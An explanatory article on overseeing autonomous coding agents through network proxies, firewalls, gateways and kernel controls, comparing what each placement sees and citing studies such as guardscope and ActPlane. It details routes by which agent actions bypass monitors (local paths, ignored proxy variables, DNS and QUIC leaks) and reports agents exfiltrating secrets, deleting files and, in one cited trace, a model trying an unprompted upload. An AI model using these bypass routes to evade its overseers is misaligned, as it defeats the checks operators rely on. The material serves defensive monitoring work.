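# Network interception as a way to oversee autonomous coding agents

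## What a coding agent sends over the network

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a shell and a file editor, working on software with little human input. In network interception, an operator oversees the agent from outside by placing a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent and the rest of the network. The proxy records the traffic and can block some of it. Companies already use this technique to inspect their employees' web traffic.

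The technique works on coding agents because the model usually sits somewhere else. The developer's machine holds only the harness, the program around the model that sends it requests, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The model runs on a provider's servers, so the agent cannot take a single step without a network connection. (An agent whose model ran on the same machine would give a proxy much less to look at.)

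A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to carry out a named action with given arguments, such as running a shell command that starts the tests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which returns either another tool call or a closing message.

### One task, step by step

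Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing test", and the fix needs a new package. The work produces two kinds of traffic. Model traffic is the requests and responses between the harness and the model provider. Tool traffic is every other connection from the harness, its tools or the programs they start. It includes the harness's own usage reports and update checks, though these don't come from tools.

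| Step | Traffic |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the developer's sentence, its own instructions and its tool definitions | Model |
| The model returns a tool call: run the tests | Model |
| The harness runs the tests | None, unless a test opens a connection |
| The harness sends the output; the model returns a call to install the missing package | Model |
| The package manager downloads the package from a public registry | Tool |
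| The harness sends the installer's output; the model returns an edit to a source file | Model |
| The harness writes the edit to disk and runs the tests again | None, with the same exception |
| The harness sends the result; the model returns a closing message | Model |
| The developer asks for a commit and a push, which takes another turn of the loop | Model for the exchange, none for the commit, tool for the push |

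Very little of a coding agent's first request comes from the developer. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each started in an empty directory with the same 21-character prompt. In the latest release of every agent, the prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. In Claude Code's request, 20 tool definitions took up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters. The prompt was unusually short, but even a 1,000-character prompt would have been under 2% of Claude Code's request. Anyone who searches this traffic for alarming words will therefore mostly be searching the vendor's standard text.

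Later requests are larger because the harness resends the conversation so far. C# Corner's *Intercepting and Decoding Claude Code API Calls Using MITM Proxy* followed a task much like the one above. The first request was 80 KB, and the next three were 95 KB after the test run, 110 KB after the agent read the failing file, and 130 KB after the edit. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same behavior in Codex. Each request is complete in itself, so the provider doesn't have to store the conversation, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This repetition helps an overseer because a proxy that misses one exchange can usually recover it from the next request, at least until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

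The steps marked "none" still leave a trace in the model traffic, which carries the command before the harness runs it and the output afterwards. But this traffic may not show everything the command did, because it contains only the command's text and whatever the program printed. A test suite that wiped a directory could appear as an instruction to run the tests, followed by a line reporting that they passed.

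Network traffic also depends on which machine runs the tool. Anthropic offers web search, web fetching and code execution as tools that run on its own servers. When an agent uses one of these, the developer's machine opens no connection to the website, and the action appears only inside the model traffic. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, despite the similar name, connects to the website from the developer's machine. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, a developer's walkthrough, isolated one session in which the agent fetched a page from example.com. The capture contained eight connections to Anthropic's model servers, three to a documentation service, one to a telemetry company and one directly from the machine to example.com.

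The documentation service in that capture was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A remote MCP server produces tool traffic, but one on the same machine often communicates with the harness through a local pipe. In that case the call does not cross the network, although the server may open network connections of its own.

*Codex CLI Proxy Configuration* (2026) separates the connections Codex makes itself (model requests, logins and telemetry) from those made by the commands it runs, because the two need separate proxy settings.

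### What encryption hides

Almost all of this traffic uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. TLS also lets the client check that it has reached the right server, and an interceptor has to deal with that check.

A harness uses certificates to check that it has reached its provider's server. A certificate is a small file that ties a server's name to a cryptographic key, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the tie. Every client has a trust store, the list of authorities it accepts. When the harness connects, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The harness checks that the name is the one it asked for and that the signature traces back to an authority on its list. If either check fails, it should abandon the connection.

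Programs on the same machine can have different trust stores, which are the lists of certificate authorities they accept. According to Anthropic's network documentation, Claude Code by default accepts both the Mozilla list that ships with it and the operating system's list. An administrator can add an authority, and any authority on the list can normally issue certificates for any server name. An intercepting proxy depends on this. It answers the client's TLS connection with a substitute certificate, reads the content, and opens a second connection to the real server.

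Without that step, an observer on the path can still see the network addresses at both ends, the timing and volume of the data, and usually the server's name. Many websites share one address, so the client has to name the one it wants before encryption begins. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the server's certificate but normally leaves this name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes a newer extension that can hide the name, though the server's address or an unencrypted name lookup may still reveal the destination. The server has to support the extension, and the walkthrough describes it as not yet widely deployed.

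In the example task, this observer would see a series of exchanges with the model provider, a download from a package registry and, when the agent pushes its changes, a connection to the service that hosts the project's code. The observer would not see the package's name or any of the commands.

Packet sizes and timing can reveal more than that. Models tend to stream their answers piece by piece, and the timing of the packets depends on what produces them. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used this to detect whether an encrypted conversation was about a chosen topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on packet sizes, directions and times. The classifiers identified which of ten models was in use with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average over the ten models), which of six categories a prompt belonged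 to 76.7% of the time, and which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing up to 90.7% of the time. Guessing would score about 10%, 17% and 10%.

These high numbers come from an easy version of the problem, in which the classifiers chose from a fixed list of answers they had trained on and the models were small and open. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that such analysis gives probabilistic answers and does not identify the process or user behind the traffic. A more basic limit for oversight is that knowing an agent is fixing a bug does not show whether it deleted a directory along the way.

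Decryption reveals full web addresses, headers and message bodies, which contain the prompts, tool calls and results. Some content remains encrypted even then. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to OpenAI in a separately encrypted form that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a proxy can read at most a summary of it. Decryption also exposes data that the proxy's operator may not want to collect. In the walkthrough, the decrypted transcript contained the developer's access token for the model service, which anyone who obtained the file could have used at the developer's expense.

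### Five harmful actions

A harmful action, for present purposes, is something an agent does that damages its user, the user's employer or a third party, and that the people with authority over the affected systems did not approve. The cause may be the model's own choice, a blunder, or instructions that someone planted in a file the agent read. Five examples cover most of the ground:

1. Sending secrets out: the agent passes a key, a password or private source code to a party that should not have it.
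2. Running a tool with hidden malicious code: the agent installs a package or starts an MCP server that does more than it advertises.
3. Scanning or entering other systems: the agent probes or logs in to machines that are no part of its task.
4. Deleting local files: the agent destroys work or data on the machine where it runs.
5. Committing a backdoor: the agent adds code to the project that will give somebody hidden access later.

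A leaked secret is a natural target for a proxy because it has to cross the network. Once an agent reads a credentials file, its next request to the model provider normally includes the contents, before any upload to a third party. In captures made between July and September 2025 for Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, testers told seven coding agents to list a file of cloud credentials and to upload a test report to a public file host. Codex read the credentials without asking for confirmation, while Gemini CLI, Google's harness, refused. Both uploaded the report, Codex after the tester approved a retry outside its sandbox. These versions are more than a year old and the agents were following instructions, so the tests are evidence of what agents could do, not of what they were inclined to do.

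Malicious tools are harder to spot. Downloading one looks like any other package download, such as the one in the example task, and the code may not use the network afterwards. Scanning creates connections, but some may stay inside the local network. According to the walkthrough, WebFetch can reach any address the developer's machine can reach, including internal wikis and administration pages. A proxy that monitors only the internet link would miss requests to those internal addresses.

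An agent may delete files or commit a backdoor without creating any tool traffic at the time. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and several stay on the machine, including direct file operations and calls to local tool servers. By their analysis, a gateway between the harness and its remote tool servers checks only the calls that pass through it. They tested four of the 15 paths and derived the rest from the design. A proxy on the model traffic is better placed because it can inspect the tool call that ordered the deletion or edit, as long as the model ordered it openly. A backdoor crosses the network later, when the agent pushes the commit, but as part of an ordinary push to an ordinary code host.

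### Recording, alerting and blocking

A proxy can record, alert or block. Recording means keeping a copy of the traffic for someone to examine later. Alerting means that a detector examines the traffic and notifies a person while the agent carries on. Blocking means withholding or refusing a message so that the action does not take place.

Blocking is the most demanding because it has to happen before the action. The proxy's last chance to stop a local deletion is to withhold the model's response, which contains the tool call the harness would run. By the time the result appears in the next request, the files are gone and the proxy can only raise an alert. When a tool runs on the provider's servers, even the response is normally too late, because the provider has already carried out the action. Responses also arrive as a stream of small events, so a proxy must hold back part of the stream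 to judge a whole command, and the agent has to wait.

A firewall can block connections by address without decrypting them. The walkthrough uses the same isolated network first to watch Claude Code and then to block its access to private addresses. Such a rule also blocks harmless connections to those addresses, and it cannot separate harmful uploads from harmless ones at a permitted destination.

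How much traffic a proxy can intercept depends on who runs it. A developer can run one on a single machine to see what a tool sends, and can limit it to one program, as the walkthrough does. An employer can run one for a whole workforce, and Claude Code works behind corporate inspection proxies if their certificate authority is in the operating system's trust store. An AI laboratory can build one into its own service. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all outbound traffic from Claude Code's cloud sessions passes through a security proxy for audit logging and abuse prevention.

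Each of these operators is in a position that could be abused. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) studied API routers, which relay traffic between agents and model providers and have access to it in plain text. A dishonest operator can alter a tool call as easily as read it, and a coding agent will carry out the altered command with the developer's authority.

An evaluator who tests agents in a sandbox has the most freedom to intercept traffic, because the evaluator usually owns the machine, the accounts and the data. Paixão and colleagues configured each harness to treat a local server as its model provider. The harness sent its first request there in readable form, so they did not have to break into an encrypted connection. Watching a whole task requires more setup, because a real model has to answer the harness's requests.

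## Choosing where to observe the agent

A control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, gave a coding agent a tool that checked patches, as described, but also deleted a system file. Neither the tool call nor its result revealed the deletion. Two controls that checked only the prompt or the tool calls allowed it. A third prevented the deletion only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. A monitor of operating-system events detected the deletion and killed the program, but the file was already gone. Joos and Pradel's own system holds each operating-system request until it decides whether to allow it. It blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

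The deletion never reached the controls that read only tool calls, so better rules would not have helped them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an audit that found the same problem in three tools, which could produce a restricted effect without going through the check on it. The paper concludes that complete enforcement is "a property of the tool surface, not of the clause set", where a clause is a rule. The remedy was a test that attempts the restricted effect with every tool able to cause it and requires a refusal each time. Anyone who builds a proxy can write a similar test for forbidden destinations.

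### Eight placements and three outcomes

Toyoda and colleagues measure this with a framework called guardscope, which pairs each of 15 paths by which an agent can act with each of eight placements for a control, and assigns an outcome to each pair. An action counts as checked if it passes through a point where the control evaluates it, bypassed if it takes effect without passing through such a point, and prevented if something outside the control's policy, such as a firewall, stops it.

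The lowest placement is a harness with no control. Three placements use a gateway, which is a proxy that checks requests between the harness and its tool servers. The plain version handles only tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP, and does not restrict other connections. An operator can add forced egress, which blocks outgoing connections that bypass the gateway, and can then route local tool servers through the gateway too. Three more placements are in the harness: its own permission checks, those checks plus a gateway, and a policy engine that runs inside the harness process and examines the arguments of each tool call. The last placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program needs to open a file, start another program or make a connection.

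Forced egress blocks both uploads of secrets and downloads of needed packages, without examining either. Its advantage is that nobody has to anticipate every tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if a developer forgets to route one tool through a check, a network rule in the operating system refuses that tool's connection, and the mistake shows up as an error instead of a silent leak. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a milder version in Claude Code. The operating system restricts the files and hosts that shell commands and their child processes can reach, and a proxy outside the sandbox allows connections by server name without decrypting them. The built-in file tools run outside this sandbox and rely on the harness's permission checks.

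None of the eight placements is a proxy on the model traffic. Toyoda and colleagues class proxies that handle only model traffic with harnesses that have no control. This makes sense for their question, since such a proxy handles the model's request for an action and not the action itself. But it understates how useful such a proxy is for oversight, because withholding the request also stops the action. An intercepting proxy on all outgoing traffic could read a direct connection before deciding whether to allow it, whereas forced egress can only refuse it.

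### Fifteen paths from a decision to its effect

For each path, the table gives a coding example and the outcome that Toyoda and colleagues derived for placements below the kernel. "Harness" covers both the permission checks and the policy engine, which they mark the same way.

| Path | Coding example | What checks it, short of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with effects only in memory | The agent updates a to-do list that the harness keeps | Harness |
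| Direct operation by the harness process | Code in the harness writes a file with no separate tool call to inspect | Nothing |
| Subprocess | The harness runs the test suite in a shell | Harness |
| Background process | A development server keeps running after its start command returns | Nothing, once the command has returned |
| Direct connection | A script downloads a data file from a website | Nothing, but forced egress prevents it |
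| Local intermediary | Test code queries a database on the same machine | Nothing |
| HTTP tool-server call | The agent opens a ticket through an issue tracker's MCP server | Gateway or harness |
| Tool-server call over a pipe | The agent queries an MCP server that the harness started locally | Harness, or a gateway that also handles local servers |
| Tool-server call over another local channel | The same query over a local socket | Harness, or a gateway that also handles local servers |
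| Wrapped call | A built-in release tool calls a deployment server itself | Gateway, if the inner call goes through it |
| Delegation | The agent gives the documentation to a sub-agent | Depends on whether the sub-agent shares the controls |
| Scheduler or daemon | The agent adds a nightly job to the system's scheduler | Nothing |
| Output without a tool call | Aider, another harness, extracts edits from the model's answer and writes them to disk | Nothing, but forced egress prevents any connection that results |
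| Other protocol operation | The harness reads a document from an MCP server | Gateway, if it evaluates that operation |
| Reverse request | An MCP server asks the harness to put a question to the model or the user | Nothing |

A plain gateway checks only one path for certain, the HTTP tool-server call. Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel: direct operations, local intermediaries, background processes, schedulers and reverse requests. The kernel placement covers 13 of the 15 paths. It misses tools that work only in memory, and it covers scheduled jobs only if its hooks (the operations it watches) include the operation that eventually runs them. Gateways are the largest group of products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, although a plain gateway has the narrowest coverage of any control they studied.

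Some entries need qualifying. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as their example of direct operations. But according to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code applies its permission rules to these tools, and operators can add their own program to inspect each call before it runs. Permission checks in Claude Code therefore cover an ordinary edit, but not a script that opens files itself.

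That gap also limits what "checked" means for a subprocess. Toyoda and colleagues treat everything a subprocess does before it returns as covered by the check on the command that started it. By that standard, the patch tool's deletion of a system file would count as checked, although nothing had examined it.

The reverse-request entry may already be going out of date. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version in which a server that needs input during a call requests it in its reply, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. A gateway that handles the call would then handle the server's request too. The older mechanism for querying the model will keep working for at least a year, so operators will encounter both. The new version also puts the operation and tool names in the HTTP headers of remote calls, so a gateway can apply simple rules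 without reading the message body, though it still needs the body to check the arguments.

Toyoda and colleagues identified the 15 paths by studying real harnesses and having two AI models propose candidates and review each other's lists. This is a sensible way to collect cases, but it can't guarantee that the list is complete.

### What happened when they ran it

To test the derived outcomes, Toyoda and colleagues built each placement as a set of containers and ran the same 15 actions through it. A program, not a model, replayed the actions through a real harness so that every run attempted the same things. Before each run, the program tried an action that the control's policy had to refuse, and it continued only after the control had refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up could have been mistaken for one with a blind spot.

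The researchers also checked the control's log of each outcome against a record of what the actions did in the Linux kernel. A monitoring program called Tracee made this record using eBPF, which runs small verified programs in the kernel. The researchers counted an outcome only after reconciling the two records. For instance, if a control logged a refusal, the kernel record had to contain no traces of the action.

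The main harness, Pi, ran under all eight placements. A second harness, OpenClaw, ran only with the plain gateway, where it produced the same counts as Pi. The finding that results don't depend on the harness is therefore based on one placement. The gateway placements used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the plain gateway placement was also run with agentgateway.

The plain gateway made decisions only on the HTTP tool-server calls. Forced egress also stopped both direct connections in the workload, and routing local servers through the gateway let it make decisions on calls sent over a pipe. Harness permissions checked both kinds of tool-server call. With harness permissions and a gateway together, eight of the 15 actions still took effect unchecked: direct connections, file writes, process launches and reads of credentials.

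The process launches are surprising because harness permissions are supposed to check subprocesses. They probably came from code in the harness and not from its shell tool, because the workload exercised only direct operations, direct connections, HTTP tool-server calls and calls over a pipe, and not subprocess execution. So the figure of eight out of 15 is specific to this workload, and harness permissions would have much more to check if a coding agent did most of its work through a shell tool.

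ActPlane, the kernel control in the runs, checked seven of the 15 actions, all among the eight that the harness and gateway had missed. It allowed six and killed one process as it launched. It covered none of the seven tool-server calls, and it missed one direct connection because of a documented gap in its hooks. A kernel control could in principle cover much more than this. ActPlane and harness permissions together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

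They conclude that combining placements below the kernel adds detail but no coverage. This is true of the five paths that all those placements miss, but their table suggests otherwise for the other ten. In the table, harness permissions check subprocesses but miss direct connections, and forced egress does the reverse, so an operator who uses both covers more than with either alone.

The study measured coverage, not how accurately a detector judges the actions it receives. A policy that allowed everything would score as well as a careful one if the same actions reached it.

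### Coverage against meaning

A kernel sensor covers the most paths, but its records are the hardest to interpret. A gateway can read the tool's name, its arguments and the request headers. Harness permissions have the tool's name and arguments, as well as the session they belong to. A kernel sensor records which files a process opened and which addresses it connected to, but not the tool's name or any message content. It also records programs that have nothing to do with the agent.

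The kernel alone gives a seriously limited view of network traffic. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending data to an attacker look the same there, because each is a connection to some address on the usual HTTPS port and TLS has normally encrypted the content by then. Their system therefore observes traffic from both the kernel and an intercepting proxy. A kernel rule refuses every connection except those to the same machine and to the proxy, which supplies the full web address and body of each request. For connections that are not web requests, the system still reveals only the destination and port.

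In Joos and Pradel's tests, a rival monitor that had neither the web address nor the body judged the attacker's connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while their own system did so in two. The systems differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the proxy, but the missing information is a plausible cause of much of it.

The volume of kernel events is also a problem. On an average harmless task, Joos and Pradel's system had to make 28,167 decisions. Fixed rules and stored decisions settled nearly all of them, leaving about eight for a language model. Joos and Pradel estimate that without those shortcuts, the model would have needed 25.5 hours per task.

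A sensor on the machine itself can also read message content from the program's encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this to match model traffic to kernel events.

### ActPlane and enforcement in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator oversee an agent from the kernel without reading any traffic. A person or an agent writes rules such as "no commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit", and the system compiles them for eBPF programs that run when a process opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection. A rule can block the operation in advance, kill the process afterwards, or let the operation proceed and send the agent a reminder.

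Rules can also track where data goes. A process that reads a secrets file acquires a label, which passes to the files it writes and the programs it starts, and a rule can forbid connections by anything with that label. This works for a script that reads a key and then contacts an unfamiliar server, but it works less well for the harness. If the harness reads the file itself, it keeps the label, yet it must go on contacting the model provider to work. The operator would have to exempt the provider, which is usually the first outside party to receive the secret.

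Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 short sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule taken from a real project. ActPlane reacted to 77.2% of the violations. Three controls at the level of tool calls reacted to between 34% and 40%, and to almost none of the violations inside an innocent-looking script. When the researchers also counted whether the agent then complied, and whether harmless sequences could finish, ActPlane scored 75.8% and the others between 45% and 49%.

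Part of that lead comes from ActPlane telling the agent which rule it broke and how to comply, which has little to do with the kernel. Without those explanations, ActPlane still reacted to 75.4% of violations, but its overall score fell to 53.7%. The detection figures are therefore the better evidence for observing the agent from the kernel, though the same team built the system and the benchmark.

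The slowdown is small, between 1.9% and 8.4% depending on the workload and the number of rules. Installation may be harder, since Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three Linux kernels they tried.

A more lasting limit is that ActPlane does not inspect file contents. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects, and 38% of them concerned file contents. In a separate test on workplace tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 cases. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside services that its hooks did not reach.

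### Which placement could observe which harm

The table below applies these points to the five example harms. The proxy column assumes that all outgoing traffic, including the model traffic, goes through an intercepting proxy that can decrypt it. Because guardscope did not test such a proxy, the entries in this column are inferred from the traffic each action produces. The gateway column assumes the plain gateway for HTTP tool servers, and the kernel column assumes hooks for the operations involved.

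| Harm | Gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel control | Intercepting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Only if the secret is in a tool-server call | The tool call, but not an upload inside a script | The file read and the connection, but not what the agent sent | The content, including secrets sent to the model provider |
| Running a tool with hidden malicious code | Calls to a remote tool and their results, but not its code | The command that installs or starts the tool, but not what the tool does | What the tool does on this machine | The download and the tool's outside connections, but not its local effects |
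| Scanning or entering other systems | Only if the agent does it through a remote tool server | The command, if it shows the target | Each connection and its address, but not its purpose | The command in the model traffic, and any probes that go through the proxy |
| Deleting local files | Nothing, in the usual case | A delete command, but not a deletion inside a script | The deletion and the file's path | The order and the reported output, but not the deletion |
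| Committing a backdoor | Nothing, in the usual case | The edit, with its text, and the commit command | The file write and the commit, but not the code | The code, if the model wrote it openly, and later the push |

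## Making all traffic go through the proxy

By default, an agent's programs connect directly to their destinations. An operator can route traffic through a proxy by giving the harness the proxy's address in place of the model provider's, by setting environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy, or by changing the network's rules so that traffic can leave only through the proxy. Only the network rules still work when a program ignores its settings.

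### Changing the provider's address

Many harnesses have a setting for the model provider's web address. If the operator changes this setting to a proxy's address, the harness sends its model requests to the proxy, which forwards them to the provider. This kind of proxy is called a reverse proxy because it takes the place of the server the client wants to reach.

ccglass, a free tool for inspecting agent traffic, sets this up with one command. It starts a proxy on the developer's machine, changes the address setting and launches the harness. The harness then sends its requests unencrypted to the proxy, without leaving the machine, and the proxy makes the encrypted connection to the provider. The developer needs no interception CA, the private certificate authority whose signature makes clients accept a proxy's substitute certificates.

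The drawback of a reverse proxy is that it receives no tool traffic and misses even some requests to the provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's WebFetch tool asks Anthropic's server whether a domain is safe, even when model requests go to a different address, unless an administrator turns the check off. Some products also lack a usable setting for sending requests to the proxy. The makers of ccglass note that it can't capture traffic from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when the developer uses Cursor's own subscription.

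ccglass can optionally expose the captured traffic to Claude Code through an MCP server. This feature is a poor fit for oversight because it would let the agent read the record its overseers are keeping.

### Setting proxy variables

An explicit proxy is one that the client is configured to use. By convention, programs read its address from the environment variables HTTPS_PROXY and HTTP_PROXY. To reach an HTTPS site, the client connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request with the site's name and port. The proxy opens a connection to the site, and the client runs TLS through it. The proxy can therefore record each destination without decrypting anything. This method covers tool traffic as well as model traffic if every program follows the convention.

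According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code respects the proxy environment variables, in upper or lower case, but does not support SOCKS, another proxy protocol. The ccglass website claims that Claude Code and Codex "completely bypass" the variables, which is wrong for Claude Code.

The claim used to be partly right for Codex. According to *Proxy Hardening in Codex CLI v0.143–v0.146* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide that cites OpenAI's release notes and code changes, Codex used to apply the proxy variables to some connections and ignore them for others. Logins, plugin downloads and WebSocket connections each had their own network code. Since version 0.146, released on July 29, 2026, all of these go through one component that checks the proxy settings first. Captures from older versions may therefore be incomplete.

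The commands that Codex runs have their own proxy settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional proxy for these commands' traffic. By default, this proxy can forward the traffic to another proxy named in the environment.

A harness that supports proxy environment variables may not receive them. Claude Code's background agents run under a supervisor process that all terminals share, and the supervisor copies its variables from whichever terminal started it. A developer who sets a proxy in one terminal can therefore have background agents that don't use it. Anthropic's solution is to put the variables in a settings file.

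A proxy setting may not cover every tool. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer found that Gradle, a build tool, needed its own proxy settings. Anthropic's *Network proxy*, which covers the Claude desktop app when a company connects it to its own model provider, lists many kinds of traffic that do not follow the app's proxy, including app updates, sessions that run on another machine and, on Linux, the shell commands in one of the app's modes. The page warns that "a proxy setting is routing, not enforcement" and advises administrators to block direct connections at the firewall.

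A proxy variable is only text, and each program's developer decides whether the program reads it. A coding agent regularly writes and runs new programs, so it can decide this too.

### Leaving the proxy as the only exit

Network rules apply to packets, whichever program sent them. simedw's blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a production system built on such rules at V7, an AI company. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a host machine. The proxy runs outside the container, so the agent can't reconfigure it. The host's firewall uses default-deny egress, which blocks all traffic leaving the container unless a rule allows it. The only allowed destination is the proxy's address and port.

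In this layout, downloading a package takes the following steps:

1. The package manager reads the proxy variable and connects to the proxy. The firewall finds the proxy's address and port on its list and lets the packets through.
2. The package manager sends a CONNECT request with the registry's name, along with a short-lived token that identifies this run of the agent. The proxy checks the name against the domains allowed for that run.
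3. The proxy looks up the registry's network address. If any address it finds is private or otherwise not on the public internet, it refuses the request. It then connects only to an address it has checked.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, applies any further rules and forwards it.

If the package manager had ignored the variable, the firewall would have logged and dropped its first packet. This system still sets the variables, but only so that ordinary programs find the proxy without extra work.

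The proxy also holds the real credentials. Programs in the container have placeholder keys, and the proxy swaps in the real ones as requests leave, so an agent that leaks its environment does not expose the real keys.

simedw first tried a simpler design that used Docker's "internal" network, which has no route to the outside world. It left gaps. Containers could still look up names, reach any open port on the proxy's container and sometimes reach services on the host. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, also have no effect on IPv6 traffic. The final design blocks name lookups, closes every port on the host except the proxy's and turns off IPv6 for the agent's network.

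One reason to block name lookups is that a lookup is itself a message to an outside server and can carry data. Another is that when a program does the lookup inside the container, it may connect to an address that doesn't match the name the proxy approved. Codex's optional proxy checks the address behind a name before it allows a connection, but OpenAI warns that the address may change after the check and recommends a control at a lower layer wherever hostile name servers are a concern. The address can't change in this way if the proxy does the lookup and then connects to the same address. Some clients must be configured to leave lookups to the proxy, and Claude Code has a setting for this.

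#### QUIC

QUIC is a newer protocol that carries HTTPS over UDP, whereas HTTP proxies traditionally handle TCP. If an agent's program used QUIC directly, an ordinary intercepting proxy would never receive the encrypted traffic. The firewall should therefore block UDP. simedw drops UDP to stop name lookups, and the same rule also stops QUIC.

Clients that support QUIC normally retry over TCP when it fails. The retry goes to the proxy if the client uses the proxy settings. Otherwise the client tries to connect directly to the destination, and the firewall blocks that too. It helps to reject UDP packets with an error instead of dropping them, so the client doesn't have to wait for a timeout. Anthropic gives the same advice about blocking optional web hosts. An operator who uses Codex's proxy for commands should also check its SOCKS settings, which permit UDP by default.

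#### What default-deny costs and catches

Default-deny interrupts an agent whenever it needs a site that isn't on the list. INNOQ's developer found that 12 entries were enough for daily work and rarely changed them. That developer doesn't let agents search the web during programming tasks, so a team whose agents read documentation would need a longer list.

The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, cannot block a destination that nobody predicted. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* recounts a trace that the AI company Cohere published in October 2026. During a test, Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried, unprompted, to upload a test string to a cloud storage address. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route out. Cohere found such behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000 and could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training.

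Default-deny doesn't stop harmful uploads to the destinations it allows, so the traffic still has to go through a proxy that can read it.

### One proxy or two

The system at V7 decrypts all traffic in one proxy, while the system in *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) uses two. The agent runs in a virtual machine, or in a container when it needs the graphics card. An egress proxy accepts only CONNECT requests to the usual HTTPS port and checks the server's name against a list of package registries, code hosts and model providers, without decrypting any traffic. A separate model proxy handles every prompt and response, and uses a small language model to look for prompt injection, which is text planted to give the agent new instructions.

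Harnesses that log in with an API key send their requests directly to a gateway, which serves as the model proxy. Claude Code on a personal subscription does not work with this gateway, so a short script intercepts its encrypted connection instead.

Splitting the proxies limits how much traffic is decrypted. The egress proxy never decrypts a login or a push, so a fault in it exposes less. But the split also means that nobody can inspect an upload to a permitted site, except through what the model traffic reveals. The egress proxy's list of permitted sites includes some model providers, so anyone who copies the design should check that only the model proxy can use those entries. Otherwise some model calls could pass through undecrypted.

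The firewall rules are on the host. A permanent rule blocks the agent's user account from reaching private networks, and session-only rules limit the agent to the egress proxy. These conflicted at first because the proxy's address is in a private range. On Linux, a rule that rejects a packet blocks it even if a separate set of rules has accepted it, so the proxy needed an explicit exception.

Winninger's design also keeps finished code off the network. The agent copies the project from a read-only folder and cannot write back to it, so the developer fetches the agent's work by hand. The developer can therefore review each change before adding it to the project, but a proxy would have no push to inspect.

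Winninger describes the system as a prototype. The paper's experiment tested coding conventions and a documentation tool by having a small model look for 11 planted backdoors, and it did not use either proxy. Winninger now recommends NVIDIA's OpenShell, a more mature sandbox, for the virtual machine and the network rules, with the message checks added on top.

### How existing systems enforce the route

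Several products and published designs put these ideas into practice. Willison's *httpjail* describes an experimental tool, written by Ammar Bandukwala of the software company Coder, that runs a single program behind a proxy. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) presents a preview feature of Microsoft Foundry, a service that hosts agents. An article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a boundary for the OpenClaw agent built from NGINX, a widely used web server and proxy. GitHub documents the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent. The table also includes Codex's optional proxy for commands.

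| System | What enforces the route | What it leaves out | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| httpjail | Firewall rules on Linux, or a restricted Docker container | Name lookups, which it allows by default | Web requests, including decrypted HTTPS |
| Foundry egress policy | The hosting platform | Connections that the platform itself requires | Calls that the agent makes in Audit mode |
| NGINX boundary | Firewall rules that drop all other egress | The reasons behind a request | One trace entry for each request |
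| Copilot firewall | GitHub's job environment | MCP servers and setup steps | Each blocked address, with the command that tried it |
| Codex command proxy | The sandbox around commands | Codex's own connections to its model | Allow and deny decisions |

The Copilot firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, so a malicious MCP server would be outside it. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that it is not a comprehensive security solution. Its reports are unusually useful, though. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears in the pull request, where people review the agent's changes. The warning includes the command responsible, which a proxy elsewhere on the network would have to infer.

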